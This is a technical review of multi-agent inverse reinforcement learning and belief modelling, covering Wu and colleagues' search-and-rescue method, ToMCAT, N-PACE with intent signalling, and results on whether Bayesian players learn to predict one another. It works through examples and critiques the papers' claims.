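To choose her own action, Ann needs a forecast of Bob's next one. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes that any combination of beliefs and profiles is equivalent to a single predicted strategy, the average of the profiles' predictions weighted by the beliefs:

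$$\hat\pi_B(a \mid h) = \sum_m b(m)\, \Pr(a \mid m, h).$$

Suppose Ann has two profiles for Bob in the two-player joint-rescue game. A keen Bob helps with probability 0.9 and a reluctant Bob with probability 0.2, and at first she thinks the two are equally likely. She therefore forecasts that Bob will help with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. Her expected reward from helping is $1.5 \times 0.55 \approx 0.83$, less than the 1 she gets from searching, so she searches.

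Now Bob helps once. The keen profile's probability rises to $0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) \approx 0.82$ and the forecast to 0.77. Helping is now worth 1.16, so a single observation has changed Ann's best response. Other histories give other answers:

| What Ann has seen | Belief that Bob is keen | Forecast that he helps | Value of helping | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Search |
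| One helpful act | 0.82 | 0.77 | 1.16 | Help |
| One search | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.42 | Search |
| One search, one helpful act | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.68 | Search |
| One search, two helpful acts | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.05 | Help |

Here, a search is stronger evidence about whether Bob is keen or reluctant than a helpful act is. A reluctant Bob is eight times as likely to search as a keen one, while a keen Bob is only 4.5 times as likely to act helpfully as a reluctant one.

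How reliable a forecast has to be depends on the payoffs. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, score a passive strategy that ignores beliefs as 0, acting on a correct belief as 1, and acting on a wrong belief as some negative number $\ell$. Acting then pays off on average only if the belief is correct with probability above

$$a^* = \frac{|\ell|}{1 + |\ell|}.$$

In the rescue game the passive strategy is to search. Ann gains 0.5 by helping if she is right about Bob and loses 1 if she is wrong, so $\ell = -2$ and $a^*$ is two thirds, the same threshold as before. If the payoff for searching were 1.2, she would have to be right 80% of the time. Beaumaster and Schrater found that the break-even accuracy rose with the loss from a wrong action in all three of their simulated tasks, including the cooperative card game Hanabi.

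The probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 in this example depend on what Ann assumes Bob expects of her, because a profile is a reward function and doesn't by itself give a probability of helping. Under the logit rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, if Bob values a successful rescue at 2.1, he helps 90% of the time when he is certain that Ann will help, but only 20% of the time when he thinks she will help with probability 0.15. Wu and colleagues handle this with PsychSim, a simulation framework in which each player, while planning, also works out the others' best actions under its models of them.

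### The algorithm line by line

Wu and colleagues write the algorithm for a team of two. Player $k$'s reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^k \cdot \phi$.

- **Line 1** takes the recorded team trajectories $\mathcal{D}$.
- **Line 2** starts a loop over the players. The passes through this loop don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel on separate computers.
- **Line 3** sets the prior $b_0(m)$ over the teammate's profiles and the features $\phi(s, a)$.
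- **Line 4** is phase one. It goes through each trajectory, applies Bayes' rule at every step, and stores the resulting belief $b_j(m)$ next to the state and joint action at step $j$.
- **Line 5** adds up the features in player $k$'s recorded behaviour, which gives the observed counts $\phi^k_{\text{emp}}$.
- **Line 6** chooses initial weights $\theta^k$. In the experiments these were uniform.
- **Line 7** starts an inner loop that runs until the weights converge.
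- **Line 8** computes a policy $\pi^k(a \mid s, b(m), \theta^k)$ for the current weights, with the teammate acting as the beliefs predict. This is the best-response step.
- **Line 9** simulates trajectories with that policy and estimates their feature counts, $\phi^k_{\text{est}}$.
- **Line 10** computes the gradient, $\phi^k_{\text{est}} - \phi^k_{\text{emp}}$.
- **Line 11** updates the weights: $\theta^k \leftarrow \theta^k - \alpha(\phi^k_{\text{est}} - \phi^k_{\text{emp}})$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
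- **Lines 12 to 14** close the two loops and return the weights of all players.

Lines 5 to 12 apply ordinary maximum-entropy IRL to one player at a time, as in Fu and colleagues' single-agent reduction. Their reduction gives the simulated teammate the policy estimated from the data, whereas here the simulated teammate behaves as player $k$ would have expected at that point.

Ignoring a player's pessimism about his teammate can make him seem to care much less about the outcome than he does. Suppose Ann always helps and Bob helps half the time. Under the logit rule, Bob is indifferent between helping and not helping, so the value $w$ he puts on a successful rescue, multiplied by the probability he assigns to Ann helping, must equal 1. If he was certain that Ann would help, $w = 1$. If he assigned a probability of only 0.55, $w = 1.82$, but an analyst who assumed he was certain would still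 infer $w = 1$.

The algorithm reconstructs Bob's doubts, which nobody observes, from an assumed list of possibilities, an assumed prior and the assumption that he updates by Bayes' rule. It computes them from the recorded trajectories, so at step 10 of a simulation, player $k$ holds the belief computed for step 10 of the recording, even if the simulated team has acted differently.

### The search-and-rescue experiment

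Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Medic and Explorer. They had chosen the players' true rewards, so they could compare them with the learned ones. At the start, neither player knows where the victims are. A player has to search a location to find a victim, and the Medic has to triage the victim before the two players evacuate them together. Only the Medic can wait or call for help.

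The data were 16 trajectories of 25 steps. The players planned two steps ahead and chose noisily, with better actions more likely. In the main test they knew each other's rewards exactly, but the learning algorithm did not have this information. Wu and colleagues ran it under four assumptions about what each player believed:

- **True model:** the player is always certain of its teammate's true reward.
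- **Opposite model:** the player is always certain that its teammate has the true weights with their signs reversed.
- **True profile listed:** the player updates its beliefs over the true profile, the opposite profile and a random one without goals.
- **True profile missing:** the player updates its beliefs over the random profile, one with only the task-related weights and one with only the social weights, such as responding to calls for help.

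Phase one worked well when the list contained the true profile, which stood out clearly from the random one. The opposite profile ended with a very low probability. When the true profile was missing, the beliefs settled on the task-only profile for the Medic but did not favour either the task-only or the social-only profile for the Explorer, whose real reward mixes the two.

With the opposite model, the weights did not converge within the limit of 30 rounds of learning. A likely reason is that, under the rules of the task, the Medic can hardly evacuate anyone if the simulated Explorer dislikes evacuating. No choice of weights will then bring the simulated count up to the roughly three evacuations per trajectory in the data, so the gradient keeps changing the weights. Some of the curves flattened, but Wu and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking learning rate. The learning rate followed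 the same schedule in the other three conditions, where the weights settled after about 15 rounds, so flat curves alone would be weak evidence of success there too.

The learned weights for those three conditions were:

| | True weight | True model | True profile listed | True profile missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medic:** distance to victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Search | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
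| Triage | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Call | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| **Explorer:** distance to caller | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

These learned weights are not close to the true ones. The Medic's true weight on evacuating is 21 times its weight on waiting, but the learned weights are about equal. Wu and colleagues write that the weights learned with belief updating are very close to those learned with the true model. This is true for the Medic, but the Explorer's weight on evacuating ranges from 0.17 to 0.76. The absolute errors in the Explorer's weights add up to 0.52 with the true model, 0.74 with the true profile listed and 0.39 with it missing. Guessing one third for every feature would have given a total of 0.33.

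Since the weights are wrong even with a perfect model of the teammate, the beliefs can't be the main cause. Wu and colleagues point to the usual ambiguity of IRL, and so they also compared behaviour. They simulated the players with the learned rewards, and added up the absolute differences between the resulting feature counts and those in the data:

| Rewards used in the simulation | Medic | Explorer |
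|---|---|---|
| True | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| Opposite | 30.55 | 14.84 |
| Learned with the true model | 4.52 | 3.06 |
| Learned with the true profile listed | 7.53 | 2.13 |
| Learned with the true profile missing | 4.50 | 1.26 |

Even the true rewards don't give zero, because two sets of 16 random trajectories never match exactly. The Explorer's behaviour is therefore about as close to the data as sampling noise allows. The Medic's is further off, but much closer than with opposite rewards. The team also evacuated between 2.63 and 2.81 victims per trajectory, nearly as many as the 2.94 under the true rewards.

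Behaviour was thus recovered better than weights. Oddly, both players did better when the true profile was missing than when it was listed, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether this difference is statistically significant.

In the last experiment, the players who produced the data did not know each other's rewards. They started by giving equal probability to the true, opposite and random reward profiles, and updated these beliefs during the task. The differences in feature counts were 2.55 for the Medic and 2.63 for the Explorer, again close to the noise level. This is the best evidence that the method can handle players who are still learning each other's rewards. The case was favourable, though, because the players actually used Bayes' rule and each other's true reward was among the profiles they considered.

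A model that produces good behaviour with the wrong weights may be enough to predict the same team on the same task, but not what the Medic would do with a new partner, as with the drivers in Chicken. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this ambiguity for players who also put some weight, positive or negative, on the others' rewards. They prove that even if we know how much weight players put on each other's rewards, observing one group in equilibrium leaves a player's own reward ambiguous. We could add a bonus for entering certain states and take it back when the player leaves them, and the behaviour would stay the same.

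Villin and Dimitrakakis show that rewards can be determined up to a constant by observing each player in at least two groups whose other members affect the game differently enough. In a two-player game, one extra player is enough to form three different pairs, whereas Wu and colleagues had data from only one. However, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the players already know one another's rewards, since otherwise their behaviour would change as they learned, so the theorem doesn't cover first encounters.

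### Dependence on the chosen profiles

Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of profiles is "paramount". In their results, learning converged with a list of true, opposite and random profiles, but failed when the belief in opposite goals was fixed regardless of evidence. These results are more encouraging than their statement that including opposite-goal profiles prevents convergence.

A profile that isn't on the list has a prior of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. Ann can then forecast badly even when some mixture of the listed profiles would give the right forecast. Suppose Bob helps 60% of the time. Ann's two profiles would predict this exactly if she gave the keen one a probability of 0.57. But Bayes' rule assumes that one of the listed profiles is true, so as evidence accumulates it moves nearly all the probability to whichever fits better, which here is the keen one. Ann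 ends up expecting help 90% of the time and always helps, for an average payoff of $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, when searching would give her 1.

The same happens whenever Bob's true rate is between about 58% and 67%. More data makes Ann more confident without improving her forecast. This illustrates the warning in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that checking whether each profile is correct isn't generally enough, because players plan with the profiles and the beliefs together.

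Wu and colleagues suggest running the method repeatedly, adding the learned rewards to the list each time until nothing changes, but they haven't tested this. The experiment gives some reason for caution, because rewards as inaccurate as the Explorer's would become profiles.

### In what sense the result is an equilibrium

Write $\hat\pi_B$ for Ann's forecast of Bob and $\hat\pi_A$ for his forecast of her. The method finds policies such that

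$$\pi_A \text{ responds to } \hat\pi_B \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_B \text{ responds to } \hat\pi_A.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, each policy is a best response to the other player's actual policy, but the algorithm has no step that compares a forecast with the policy it is supposed to predict. Line 8 uses the profiles, and the loop for one player never reads the weights learned for the other. The loops can therefore run in parallel, but nothing ensures that the resulting policies are best responses to each other.

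Ann can therefore end up helping while Bob searches, as in the earlier example, even if both update their beliefs correctly. If Bob uses the same two profiles for Ann, with equal priors, each player starts with a forecast of 0.55 that the other will help. Both should search in the first round, but Bob helps by mistake. In the second round, Ann has seen Bob help, so she forecasts 0.77 and helps. Bob has seen Ann search, so he forecasts 0.28 and searches. By the third round, each has seen the other help once and search once, so both forecast 0.45 and search.

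The search-and-rescue experiment provides some indirect evidence that the learned policies are compatible. In each condition the evacuation counts are identical for both roles, which suggests that Wu and colleagues simulated the two learned players as a team, and that team behaved much like the original one. But a team can resemble the demonstrations without being in equilibrium, and they didn't measure how much either player could gain by deviating. "Decentralised best responses to perceived models" would be a more accurate name than "decentralised equilibrium".

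The paper's claim about $n$-player, general-sum problems is untested and appears only in one sentence of the conclusion. The equations extend easily to more players, with a separate belief for each teammate, but that doesn't show that the method would still recover behaviour. The experiments also provide little evidence about general-sum games, because the Medic and the Explorer both want the victims evacuated. Even in the opposite-goals condition, the players had false beliefs about each other's goals but no real conflict.

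### Follow-up work and data from people

One of the method's three developers has since worked on a successor, *ToMCAT*. Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025) write that the 2023 method and its relatives work only with fixed profiles, a fixed number of teammates or both, and that updating beliefs explicitly can become intractable as teams grow. ToMCAT instead uses a neural network to predict a teammate's next action and the signs of its reward weights. A second network uses these predictions to generate a plan for the whole team, and the player replans when events depart from the plan.

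Sequeira and colleagues trained the networks on 21,000 trajectories from simulated pairs with seven different profiles in the cooking game Overcooked. They then paired a ToMCAT player with a partner trained by reinforcement learning. The team earned 20 points for each soup it served:

| What the player's plans took into account | With four past recordings of the partner | Without recordings |
|---|---|---|
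| Neither its own profile nor the partner | 10.88 | 10.64 |
| Its own profile only | 14.24 | 14.24 |
| Its own profile and predictions about the partner | 23.52 | 12.52 |

Modelling the partner clearly helped when recordings were available, although two policies trained together scored 41.96. The advantage disappeared without recordings. This result doesn't support Sequeira and colleagues' description of theory-of-mind inferences as crucial "especially when no prior information is provided". They suggest that the training data were too uniform, because the networks had only seen partners who had trained together and had always had past recordings to work from. The test was also easier than a first meeting between strangers, because the partner's policy had been trained with the ToMCAT player's profile, so only one side had anything to learn. Like its predecessor, ToMCAT has been tried only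 in teams of two.

Neither method has been tested on data from people. Wu and colleagues called this the natural next step in 2023, and Sequeira and colleagues still listed it as future work in 2025. Related methods have used human data. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) applied an earlier theory-of-mind approach to driving data, and Chandra, Karnan and colleagues learned rewards from the movements of pedestrians in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2025).

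*Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* comes closest to testing the beliefs themselves. It infers players' goals together with their beliefs about one another's strategies. In a cooperative hallway task, the goals it inferred for people changed as they became more proficient. In a non-cooperative task, monkeys' inferred predictions about each other correlated with their social hierarchy. This is evidence that such beliefs capture something real, but it can't show that the inferred rewards are correct, because the true reward weights of people and monkeys are unknown.

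## When all players learn about one another at once

In the ToMCAT tests, only the player had anything to learn, because its partner had trained with the player's profile. When two strangers meet, both are learning. Each acts on its current estimate of the other's reward, so its behaviour changes as that estimate changes, even though its own reward stays the same.

### The expert-peer assumption

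To infer Bob's reward from his actions, Ann needs to know what he believed about her when he acted. Many methods assume that Bob already knows Ann's true reward, which Soltanian and Zhang call treating the peer as an expert. This is convenient because Ann knows her own reward and can put it into her model of Bob. But if Bob is still learning, her estimate of his reward will be biased.

Suppose Ann's reward leads her to help in 90% of rounds of the two-player joint-rescue game. Bob values a successful rescue at 1.5 and follows the logit rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, which Ann knows. If she also assumes that he expects her to help 90% of the time, she will infer the following:

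| Bob's actual estimate that Ann will help | How often he helps | Value of a rescue that Ann infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 52% | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 67% | 1.50 |

The analyst who ignored Bob's pessimism in the previous section made the same mistake. But Ann is also a player, so her mistake affects what Bob sees next. If she infers 0.83, she thinks Bob prefers searching even when he is sure of her help. She then expects him to help at most 42% of the time, which makes helping worth 0.63 to her, so she switches to searching. Bob sees this, lowers his estimate of her and helps even less. If Ann keeps helping, Bob's estimate rises towards 0.9 and the bias disappears.

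### Peer-aware cost estimation

Soltanian and Zhang's method, N-PACE, drops the expert-peer assumption by having each player track what the other has learned. It extends PACE, a 2025 method for two-player games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Both methods use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In N-PACE, actions are continuous, such as how hard to brake. Each player's cost function has a known form with an unknown parameter, such as a target position.

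Ann's and Bob's true parameters are $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Ann estimates Bob's parameters as $\hat\theta_B$, and Bob estimates Ann's as $\hat\theta_A$. Ann follows the policy $\pi_A(s; \theta_A, \hat\theta_B)$ and Bob follows $\pi_B(s; \hat\theta_A, \theta_B)$.

To get from parameters to policies, a player has to solve a game, which N-PACE does approximately. It simulates a trajectory from initial policies, then approximates the dynamics near that trajectory as linear and the costs as quadratic. Solving this simpler game with standard equations gives new policies and a new trajectory, and the procedure repeats until the trajectory stops changing. The result is a local Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by making a small change to their own strategy alone, though a larger change might still help.

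At each time step, Ann does the following:

1. She solves the game with her true parameter $\theta_A$ and her estimate $\hat\theta_B$, and takes the action that the solution prescribes.
2. She solves the game again with $\hat\theta_A$ and $\hat\theta_B$. This predicts Bob's action, and also the action that Bob expects from her.
3. She compares both predictions with what the two players actually did, and updates both estimates.

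With a gradient learning rule and learning rate $\alpha$, her update for Bob is

$$\hat\theta_B \leftarrow \hat\theta_B - \alpha \, \nabla_{\hat\theta_B}\pi_B^\top \left[ \pi_B(s; \hat\theta_A, \hat\theta_B) - a_B \right].$$

Under the expert-peer assumption, the same formula would contain $\theta_A$ in place of $\hat\theta_A$. Ann can't observe $\hat\theta_A$, because it is Bob's private estimate. But she knows her own actions, so she can reconstruct it if she also knows his starting estimate and his learning rule.

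Differentiating through the whole repeated procedure would be slow, so Soltanian and Zhang differentiate only the solution of the last linear-quadratic game and treat the trajectory that game was built around as fixed.

### The two error recursions

Soltanian and Zhang's Proposition 1 compares the two approaches for games in which a player's action is linear in its own parameter. This is typical when the parameter is a goal position. Bob's action is then

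$$a_B = M_B(s, \hat\theta_A)\,\theta_B + S_B(s, \hat\theta_A) + w_B,$$

where $M_B$ measures how strongly his action reflects his parameter, $S_B$ collects everything else and $w_B$ is observation noise. Let $e_B = \hat\theta_B - \theta_B$ be Ann's error about Bob, and $e_A = \hat\theta_A - \theta_A$ Bob's error about Ann.

A peer-aware Ann uses the same $\hat\theta_A$ in her prediction that Bob used in his action. When she subtracts his action from her prediction, the $S_B$ terms cancel, and her error follows

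$$e_B' = (I - \alpha M_B^\top M_B)\, e_B + \alpha M_B^\top w_B.$$

An Ann who treats Bob as an expert uses $\theta_A$ instead, so the terms no longer cancel. Write $\tilde M_B$ for $M_B(s, \theta_A)$ and $C_B$ for how much Bob's action changes when his estimate of Ann changes. Her error then follows

$$e_B' = (I - \alpha \tilde M_B^\top \tilde M_B)\, e_B + \alpha \tilde M_B^\top C_B\, e_A + \alpha \tilde M_B^\top w_B.$$

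The middle term couples the two players' errors. Bob's mistake about Ann becomes part of Ann's mistake about Bob, and vice versa. N-PACE removes the coupling because Ann predicts Bob's action from the estimate he actually used. The paper prints a minus sign before the middle term, but expanding its definitions gives a plus. The argument works either way.

A one-dimensional case without noise shows how much the coupling matters. Let $M_B = \tilde M_B = 1$ and $C_B = c$, with the same values for Ann, and suppose both errors start equal. Under the expert-peer assumption, each step multiplies them by $1 - \alpha(1 - c)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, about 8% of the initial error remains after 50 steps, compared with 0.5% for N-PACE. With $c = 1.2$, the errors grow at every positive learning rate.

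Proposition 1 guarantees that N-PACE converges if the learning rate $\alpha$ is below $2\mu/L^4$, where $L$ bounds the size of $M_B$ and $\mu > 0$ is a lower bound on how much Bob's actions reveal about his parameter on average. With a constant learning rate, noise leaves some error, but this error disappears if the rate shrinks over time. If Bob's actions don't depend on his parameter, $\mu$ is zero and there is no guarantee, just as nobody could infer the value of a rescue from players who always search.

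Some of the paper's wording overstates the case against the expert-peer assumption. Soltanian and Zhang write that the assumption introduces a bias that persists throughout the interaction, but in their recursion both errors can still shrink to zero if the coupling is weak, as with $c = 0.5$. The proposition also doesn't cover their driving experiments, where the unknown parameter multiplies a safe-distance term and so changes the curvature of the cost.

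### Tests with a lander and two cars

The first of three simulated tests uses a lunar lander with two controllers. A simulated human sets the lander's angle and knows only the target's horizontal position, while an autonomous agent sets the thrust and knows only the vertical position. Each has five seconds to learn the missing coordinate from the other's behaviour.

With N-PACE, both estimates converged to the true values and the lander came down close to the target. Under the expert-peer assumption, the estimates overshot and the lander missed the target. It also missed with a method that fitted a simple model to the partner's past actions without any game theory. Both controllers had their lowest costs with N-PACE. The players' interests were almost identical, since their costs differed only in the penalty on each player's own control effort.

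In the second test, a red car merges into a blue car's lane. Each car's parameter is the weight it gives to keeping a safe distance, so a lower value means a more aggressive driver. The true values were 5 for the blue car and 80 for the red one, and each car initially assumed 100 for the other. Soltanian and Zhang explain in an early draft that they chose a case where full information and N-PACE both lead to a safe merge but the expert-peer assumption doesn't. The test therefore shows that the assumption can be dangerous, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

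The test also included 50 runs in which each car guessed the other's starting estimate at random between 30 and 170, when it was really 100. N-PACE still converged to the true parameters every time and did better than the expert-peer method, but it began to diverge when the errors in these guesses exceeded 70%. It also converged in 50 runs where each car misjudged the initial variance of the other's beliefs, and hence how fast the other learned, by up to 55%.

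### Signalling intent

If Ann knows how Bob learns from her actions, she can choose actions that teach him her parameter. Soltanian and Zhang add a penalty for Bob's remaining error to her cost:

$$J_A(s, a_A, a_B) + \eta \,\lVert \hat\theta_A' - \theta_A \rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat\theta_A'$ is Bob's estimate after he sees her next action, and $\eta$ sets how much she cares about being understood. Planning her signals over the whole interaction would be too slow, so she looks only one step ahead.

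Soltanian and Zhang prove that a larger $\eta$ never makes Bob's error after that step larger. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be Ann's best actions for $\eta_1 < \eta_2$, and let $J$ and $E$ be the cost and Bob's squared error that each produces. Since each action is best for its own $\eta$,

$$J(a_2) + \eta_2 E(a_2) \leq J(a_1) + \eta_2 E(a_1), \qquad J(a_1) + \eta_1 E(a_1) \leq J(a_2) + \eta_1 E(a_2).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $E(a_2) \leq E(a_1)$, so signalling never increases Bob's error. Soltanian and Zhang title this corollary "Intent communication never hurts", which is true only of that error. Substituting $E(a_2) \leq E(a_1)$ into the second inequality gives $J(a_1) \leq J(a_2)$, so signalling never lowers Ann's cost at that step and may raise it. Any benefit to her has to come later, from Bob's better response.

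The third test, two cars crossing at an intersection, shows both the drawback and the benefit. Soltanian and Zhang ran it 300 times with each method, using random aggressiveness values between 20 and 50. They also tried a cautious method that does no inference and plans for the worst possible opponent.

| | Collisions in 300 runs | Failure rate | Average control effort (m/s²) | Average crossing time (s) |
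|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0 | 0% | 5.00 | 1.497 |
| Expert-peer assumption | 13 | 4.33% | 4.92 | 1.593 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.33% | 4.86 | 1.599 |
| N-PACE, $\eta = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.33% | 5.42 | 1.521 |
| N-PACE, $\eta = 1$ | 0 | 0% | 5.44 | 1.499 |
| N-PACE, $\eta = 10$ | 0 | 0% | 5.45 | 1.489 |
| Planning for the worst | 2 | 0.66% | 6.23 | 1.651 |

Without signalling, N-PACE had four collisions, fewer than a third as many as the expert-peer method. With signalling at $\eta = 1$, it had none and made the crossing about as fast as with full information, but used 12% more control effort. The difference between four collisions and none could be luck, because even if signalling made no difference, all four would occur in the same condition one time in eight. With no collisions in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

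These cars signal honestly because the formula rewards them for it. Knowing Bob's learning rule would also let Ann teach him a false parameter, which can be tempting when their interests partly conflict.

### What the players must already share

N-PACE assumes that both players see every state and action and know the form of each other's cost function. Each player must also know the other's learning rule well enough to run it, though the two rules can differ.

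If the players also start from the same estimates, the learning is effectively centralised, because both players keep identical copies of a record that a central observer could have kept. Their true parameters remain private.

This assumption is realistic for machines with a common designer. Soltanian and Zhang mention drones that avoid communicating for security reasons. They also argue that there are often strong prior expectations, for instance about how aggressive drivers usually are. The assumption is less realistic for a robot and a person, and they leave the problem of learning someone's learning rule to future work. A level-2 model partly addresses this problem, because it infers what the other player believes about one's reward instead of calculating it from a known starting point.

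The evidence for more than two players is thin. Soltanian and Zhang state in the conference paper that an extended version demonstrates the method with more than two agents, but the early draft of that version contains no such result. They write in the draft that they focus on two players "without loss of generality to more agents", and all three tests have two players. They add in the conference paper that large systems remain computationally demanding.

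### When Bayesian players learn to predict one another

A more general theory concerns whether players can learn to predict one another without knowing how the others learn. Its results hold for any number of players, though in a simpler setting where the same matrix game repeats forever.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider a repeated game with $n$ players who each know their own payoffs and have prior beliefs about the others' strategies. A strategy is a rule for the whole repeated game, such as "help until somebody searches, then search forever". The players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoffs. Kalai and Lehrer prove that if the beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually played, the players eventually predict one another accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

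A simple way to satisfy the condition is for each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability $\varepsilon$, however small. Let $P(h)$ be the true probability of a history $h$ and $Q_i(h)$ the probability that player $i$ gave it at the start. Then $Q_i(h) \geq \varepsilon P(h)$ for every history, and therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_P[D_t] = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log \frac{P(h_T)}{Q_i(h_T)}\right] \leq \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{for every } T.$$

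Here $h_T$ is the history after $T$ rounds, and $D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast for round $t$ is from the true probabilities and is zero only for a perfect forecast. The sum of the $D_t$ stays below a fixed limit however many rounds are played, so the forecasts have to become accurate.

Suppose Ann initially gives Bob's true strategy a probability of one in a thousand. Her total error is then at most 6.9. Each round in which she forecasts a 55% chance of help when the true chance is 90% adds about 0.29 to this total, so on average she can make an error of this size in at most 24 rounds.

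The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. If Ann and Bob each start out nearly certain that the other will always search, they will both search forever and their predictions will be right. The players also don't need to learn one another's rewards. Ann and Bob predict each other perfectly without finding out what a rescue is worth to the other.

### When rational players cannot

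Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that this kind of learning fails in some games. Their example is a version of matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. B buys A an ice cream if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. They play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

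Suppose B has been alternating and A expects tails next. A wants to match, so A will show tails. If B predicts A well, B will foresee this and show heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Whenever one player is sure to choose a particular side, the other can exploit it. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

But a rational player randomises only when both sides are exactly equally good. Suppose B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if

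$$0.127\,u(\text{buy ice cream}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy milkshake}),$$

where $u$ is how much B likes each outcome. B's forecast depends on the history so far, and at any point there are only finitely many possible histories. If B's tastes come from a continuous distribution, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations exactly is zero. Somebody therefore predicts badly every day.

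This version of the argument, which Foster and Young credit to Jordan, covers players who care only about today's prize. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead. They take any finite two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action some probability, and add small random amounts to its payoffs. Each player knows the distribution of these amounts but sees only its own payoffs. Foster and Young prove that, for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any prior beliefs and any learning rule based on observed actions.

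For matching pennies, the proof has four steps:

1. Each player can guarantee about zero by tossing a coin. The game is nearly zero-sum, so if both players predict well, both must expect about zero.
2. Both must therefore be randomising. If A were nearly certain to show heads, B would foresee it and expect much more than zero.
3. The same reasoning applies to the following rounds, so there must be some point after which both players randomise for $m$ rounds in a row, for any $m$ we choose.
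4. A player who randomises for $m$ rounds must be indifferent between $m$ heads and $m$ tails. If $m$ is large, this fixes one combination of the player's payoffs exactly, given the others. With continuously distributed payoffs, the probability of this is zero.

"Never learns to predict" means that the average squared error of the forecasts doesn't go to zero, so the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* states that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". An outsider might not notice these errors, because if both players best-respond to how often the other has shown heads so far, their long-run frequencies approach the Nash equilibrium even though their day-to-day predictions stay bad.

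The result extends to $n$ players, but the extension isn't very informative. Foster and Young add $n - 2$ players who each have one action that is always best, so the difficulty still comes from the original two. They then note that adding normally distributed errors to the payoffs of any finite game gives some chance of ending up near such a game.

That chance can be tiny. For the two-player joint-rescue game to turn into matching pennies, one player would have to prefer searching when the other helps and helping when the other searches. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, one payoff difference would have to shift by 3.5 of its standard deviations and another by 7. In the actual game, a player who is sure the other will help wants to help too, so confident predictions can come true. The impossibility result is a problem mainly for players who have a reason to be unpredictable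 to each other.

It doesn't contradict the N-PACE results either. Players in N-PACE's games can vary their actions by degrees, so a slightly more aggressive driver brakes slightly less. They therefore don't need to randomise, as they would if they could only choose heads or tails, and each action reveals something about the parameter.

### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and Foster and Young's are both correct, but they make different assumptions about the players' priors. Kalai and Lehrer assume a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior includes the strategies the others actually use. Foster and Young don't restrict the priors, and their theorem implies that in their games no prior contains a grain of truth for more than a negligible share of the possible payoffs.

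A prior that seems broad can still exclude the truth. Suppose each matching-pennies player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and considers every value from 0 to 1 possible. Each player will then nearly always expect one side to do slightly better, and so will show heads for sure on some days and tails for sure on others. Neither plays with a fixed probability, so both use strategies that the other had ruled out. Foster and Young cite Nachbar, who argues that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs that includes the players' own best responses.

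For reward profiles, the condition has two parts. The true profile must be on the list, as Bob's 60% rate of helping showed in the previous section. The player must also know what strategy each profile leads to, which depends on what that player believes about everyone else. A prior over rewards alone doesn't meet this second requirement. N-PACE meets it by assuming that each player knows the other's learning rule.

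Later work looks for a set of strategies large enough to include the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the set possible. This is difficult because players who predict one another can end up in an infinite regress. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle can randomise when an answer would contradict itself. The environments that programs with this oracle can compute then include ones containing other Bayesian players of equal power, so each player's prior has a grain of truth.

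*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), an expanded version of that paper, extends the construction to larger sets of actions and observations. It also uses the construction to build a player with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also solves the grain-of-truth problem for self-predicting players, using reflective oracles and a variant of them that it introduces.

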